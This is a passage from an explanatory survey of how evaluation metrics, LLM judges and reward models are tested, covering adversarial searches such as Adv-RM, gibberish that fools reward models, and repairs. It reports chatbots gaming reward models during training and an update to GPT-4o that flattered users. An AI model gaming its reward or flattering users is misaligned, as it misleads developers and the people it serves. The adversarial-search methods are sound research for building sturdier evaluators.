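For the same reason, the number of tests a metric passes is a poor measure of its quality. BLEU, an old metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, passed every translation test, but newer metrics that failed some of them agree better with human judgments.

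He and colleagues also tried to combine the two methods. They wrote a program that deleted or replaced words in a translation while keeping its BERTScore high. BERTScore uses a model's internal representations to measure how similar a text is to a reference. The program found errors that their planted tests had missed, such as "an 44 year old" and "eight" in place of "seven". But when they turned these patterns into general rules and applied them to all the translations, BERTScore penalized the errors overall.

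Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, instead had a language model damage reference texts to six set degrees, from harmless paraphrase to severe invention. They ranked metrics by how well their scores followed the degree of damage, and compared this ranking with one based on human judgments. The two rankings often correlated above 0.9 for question answering in Czech and Slovak, but only between 0.28 and 0.49 for English-to-Czech translation, possibly because the real translation systems are all good and make subtler mistakes than the planted ones.

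When a model writes the planted errors, it is also harder to tell whether a poor result comes from the evaluator or the test material. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one small model wrote pairs of answers, one meant to satisfy a requirement and the other to violate it, and another small model judged them. The judge's verdict changed in the intended direction for only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and in the opposite direction for 17.8%. The researchers had inspected the pairs by hand, and without that check it would be hard to tell whether the judge or the pairs caused these results.

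*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) automates the choice of errors as well. Its program reads a description of what a judge should measure, invents suitable errors, and checks that each altered text contains the intended error. Ludwick and Hsiao used it to rank 11 judges by how well they detect claims that a source doesn't support. The ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with one based on human labels, compared with 0.10 for *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for which people chose the kinds of error in advance.

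## Reward models set against each other

A reward model scores the quality of a chatbot's response to a prompt. Like log-probabilities, these scores can be used to rank any two texts, so researchers can search for pairs of responses that two reward models rank differently. Mistakes in these scores matter more than mistakes in a fluency metric, because developers train chatbots to write whatever scores well.

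### How preferences become a score

A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label on the one that people preferred. Training adjusts the scores, written r, to make those preferences as likely as possible under this formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If response A scores one point more than response B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. With a lead of three points, it is 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the difference, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*

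OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such scores shape a chatbot. During training, the chatbot writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the others less likely. Developers usually also penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting point. A simpler method has the chatbot write several responses and shows the user the one with the highest score, without changing the chatbot itself.

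For mathematics and code, developers now mostly use programs that check the answer, which allow much longer training. But Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reward models based on preferences remain valuable for tasks such as counselling and creative writing, where no program can verify whether a response is good.

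### Training spreads whatever the reward model overrates

If a reward model overrates some kind of response, training makes the chatbot produce more of it. Baldo and colleagues trained one chatbot on counselling conversations and another on story prompts, for 200 steps each. The reward models' scores kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks rose at first and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A rater who saw only one counselling reply would have little reason to object to the "Okay".

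The same thing has happened to released products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the signal scored responses with those words higher than other responses to the same problem. The habit then spread to conversations where users hadn't selected that personality. A year earlier, an update to GPT-4o had made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI thinks a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed by weakening the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

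Ordinary accuracy tests do little to reveal such problems. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), the best reward models agree with the labelled preferences 94% of the time in one version of RewardBench, a standard test, and 84% of the time in another. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. The chatbot trained with the reward model that scored slightly higher on two of the three benchmarks got far worse during training.

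Eisenstein and colleagues had found something similar with sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Within a set, accuracy on held-out preferences typically varied by about one percentage point or less. But when each model picked the best of 16 new responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. As with the random pairs of Reddit sentences, the standard test contained too few cases that could distinguish the models.

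### A floor under one score and pressure on the other

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for responses that do separate them. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a generator to write responses that one reward model, the target, scores above a threshold and a second reward model scores very low. With both models' scores rescaled to the same mean and spread, the problem is:

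maximise r(target) − λ × r(second)

subject to r(target) > T

T is the average score the target gives the generator's responses to that prompt before this training begins. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so lowering the second model's score by one point counts about ten times as much as raising the target's by one.

This is close to the sentence search, which held the accepting model's log-probability above a floor while driving the rejecting model's down:

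| | Sentence search | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Text | An eight-word sentence | A whole response to a prompt |
| Floor | The accepting model's score for the original | The target's average score for ordinary responses |
| Pushed down | The rejecting model's log-probability | The second reward model's score |
| Method | Swapping one word at a time | Training a generator |
| Roles | Each model takes both | One model is the target, and the other serves as a guide |

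The generator, a small Llama model, learns by trial and error. A response that clears the threshold earns the difference in the formula above. One that misses it earns the target's score minus a large constant. Here are three responses with invented scores, a threshold of 0, λ = 10 and a constant of 25:

| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | What the generator earns |
|---|---|---|---|
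| A | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 + 20 = 20.5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| C | −1 | −3 | −1 − 25 = −26 |

Without the threshold, C would get 29 and win, though both models score it low. With equal weights (λ = 1), B would beat A by 4 to 2.5, even though both models rate B above average and differ only on how good it is. In a simulation, the full method succeeded on 93% of prompts, compared with 16% with equal weights and none without the threshold.

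A trained generator that has found a weakness can exploit it on many prompts, whereas the sentence search has to start again with each original sentence. However, the generator's responses tend to resemble each other.

A more basic difference is that reward scores don't have to add up to one, as probabilities do, so a reward model could in principle score any number of bad responses above the threshold. The threshold therefore excludes less than it did for sentences.

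### What the annotators thought

A low score from a second model doesn't prove that a response is bad, so Bukharin and colleagues had four annotators check. They applied the method to three reward models then among the best on RewardBench. For each method and reward model, the annotators compared about 50 pairs of responses without knowing which method had produced them, and they could call the two responses similar in quality. An attempt counted as successful if the target reward model gave the higher score to the response the annotator considered worse.

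| Target | Adv-RM, annotators | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Synonym swaps, annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The bad responses had obvious faults, such as stretches of nonsense or text that added nothing to the question. Each reward model had a different weakness. With so few pairs, the gap between 83% and 79% is well within the margin of error, but the gap between Adv-RM and synonym swaps exceeds it.

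As with the rewritten sentences, the high percentages come from texts selected because one model overrates them, so they don't measure how often these reward models are wrong about ordinary responses.

Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the mistakes by Llama-Nemotron 70B, whereas people confirmed 83%. One reason may be that a language-model judge's verdict counted only if it preferred the same response in both orders of presentation. Bukharin and colleagues also suggest that such responses can fool the judges. The judge and the target belong to the same family of models, so a shared weakness is plausible. Without the human annotators, the search might have seemed to have mostly failed on this target.

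The researchers also trained chatbots against each target for three times as long as was useful and had the annotators judge the results. The target's preference was wrong in only 18% to 24% of those pairs. So even overlong ordinary training mostly did not reach faults as obvious as the ones Adv-RM found. Whether those faults matter in practice depends on whether removing them helps.

### Disagreement as an alarm

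If a second reward model can identify bad responses, developers might treat disagreement between reward models as a warning. Bukharin and colleagues tested this in their simulation, where a large reward model stood in for human judgment. They trained two smaller reward models on its preferences, using different random seeds, and compared the large model's score with the amount of disagreement between the two smaller models.

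Disagreement was almost uncorrelated with quality on ordinary responses (−0.05), but on responses from the search the correlation was −0.70, so greater disagreement usually went with a worse response.

The second figure partly reflects how the search works. The search keeps the target's score at about the level of ordinary responses, so the size of the disagreement depends mostly on how low the second model scores the response. The correlation therefore shows that the second model's very low scores were usually justified. Other kinds of disagreement, such as one model rating a good response as merely decent, might mean nothing.

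Some training methods subtract a penalty for disagreement from every response's score. If disagreement is barely related to quality on ordinary responses, the penalty adds noise to most of the training, as Bukharin and colleagues also conclude. Flagging only extreme disagreement makes more sense. Their filter keeps a response only if its disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If disagreement follows a bell curve, about 2.5% of ordinary responses would also exceed that level. A developer who checked 100,000 ordinary responses would flag about 2,500, many of them presumably by mistake, so people would still need to read the flagged responses.

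Some evidence suggests that reward models disagree more when training goes wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summariser against one reward model and regularly had pairs of reward models rank its outputs. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting was weak. They also differed more between reward models from separate pretraining runs. A second model with a different origin would therefore give a more useful warning than a copy with another random seed.

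### A thousand pairs and two rounds

The responses found by the search can also serve as training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each one with an ordinary response that the target had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary response as better, which required no human labelling. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preferences, trained a new reward model from scratch, and ran the search again on it. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

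Chatbots trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Peak quality rose only slightly in the simulation, so the main benefit is that training stays stable for longer. Other language models judged the chatbots in this part of the study. The repaired model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the improvement barely showed on this benchmark.

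Using more than about 1,000 pairs made the final chatbot worse, probably because the generator's responses were too similar. Some labels may also be wrong, since the repair relies on the second model's output. For the two Nemotron models, the annotators did not confirm the mistake in about a fifth of the pairs.

The whole process took 672 hours of computation on A100 GPUs, compared with 224 hours for ordinary training. Most of the extra time went into training the generator twice.

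### Tests on newer reward models

Work from 2026 suggests that such repairs help but don't last. Baldo and colleagues collected responses that showed the bad habits their counselling chatbot had picked up, and turned them into about 15,000 new pairs. They added these to the reward model's original 30,000 training pairs. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as before (78.6% against 78.5%). When they trained the chatbot against it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward score kept climbing, though most of the chatbot's bad habits were new.

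This isn't a direct retest of Adv-RM, because it used far more pairs, and they came from ordinary training instead of a search between two reward models. The results are also compatible, since Bukharin's team reported only that Adv-RM delayed reward hacking.

Baldo and colleagues got better results by correcting scores during training. Every five steps, a language model examines a sample of the chatbot's responses for recurring faults that the reward model seems to reward. Another model then checks every response and deducts points for those faults. Late in training, the counselling chatbot scored 3.84 on the outside benchmark, compared with 3.39 without the deductions. The method can detect a fault only after it has appeared, but it needs no new reward model.

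In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tried to edit responses that people had rejected so that a reward model would score them above the preferred ones. They tested up to 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, and replacing words with ones proposed by a masked language model succeeded 99.3% of the time. Bukharin's team had generated at most 100 versions of each response, so its lower success rates for synonym swaps, 13% to 20%, reflect the size of the search as much as the reward models. The two studies also count success differently, since Tamber and colleagues assumed that the edited response was still the worse one, while Bukharin's team had annotators check.

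They then trained reward models to resist several kinds of edit at once. The success rate of character-level and similar simple edits fell from 93.3% to 62.7%, but word swaps still worked 97.0% of the time, although they took more steps. Resistance to one kind of edit often didn't carry over to another. Despite these remaining weaknesses, a language-model judge preferred chatbots trained with these reward models about 46% of the time and those trained with the original ones 39–43% of the time, with the rest tied.

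Even the top-ranked reward model on RewardBench 2 scored meaningless text above GPT-5's answers in at least 97.6% of cases, as Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They found this text without using a second reward model. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, by Pathmanathan and Huang, also does without one, using the reward model itself to find responses that it misjudges.

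### Faults that both models share

Like the sentence search, Adv-RM misses mistakes that both models make, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that responses found by targeting one reward model seldom fooled the others. This offers limited reassurance, because the generator received little reward for a response unless the second model scored it low. Llama-Nemotron 70B was the second model in the searches against the other two, so those searches already avoided responses that would fool it.

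Adding more reward models helps only if their mistakes differ. Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of five were harder to exploit than single models, particularly if the five came from separate pretraining runs. Chatbots trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answers, because all five reward models overrated them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training against the average verdict of four language models ended in the same late collapse as training against one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that averaging removes independent errors but can't correct shared ones. Regularly updating the reward model may not solve this either, because a reward model and a chatbot that adapt to each other can settle on shared errors, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

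Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose each of J reward models makes an error with two independent parts, one shared by all the models and one of its own. If V stands for the variance of each part, then

error variance of the average score = V(shared) + V(own) / J

expected disagreement = V(own) × (J − 1) / J

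where disagreement is the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. Here are two invented pairs of reward models:

| | V(shared) | V(own) | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Second pair | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The second pair disagrees four times as much, but its average score is more accurate, so a developer who trusted the pair with less disagreement would choose the less accurate one.

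No analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the reward models share. If every model overrates a response by two points, the scores are the same as if the response really were two points better. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or a program that checks the answer. Outside ratings contain errors too, and Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in a single set of ratings looks just like a shared error. A second, independent set can correct for this, but in a test on school mathematics problems they estimated that a useful measurement would take about 100,000 pairs of responses.
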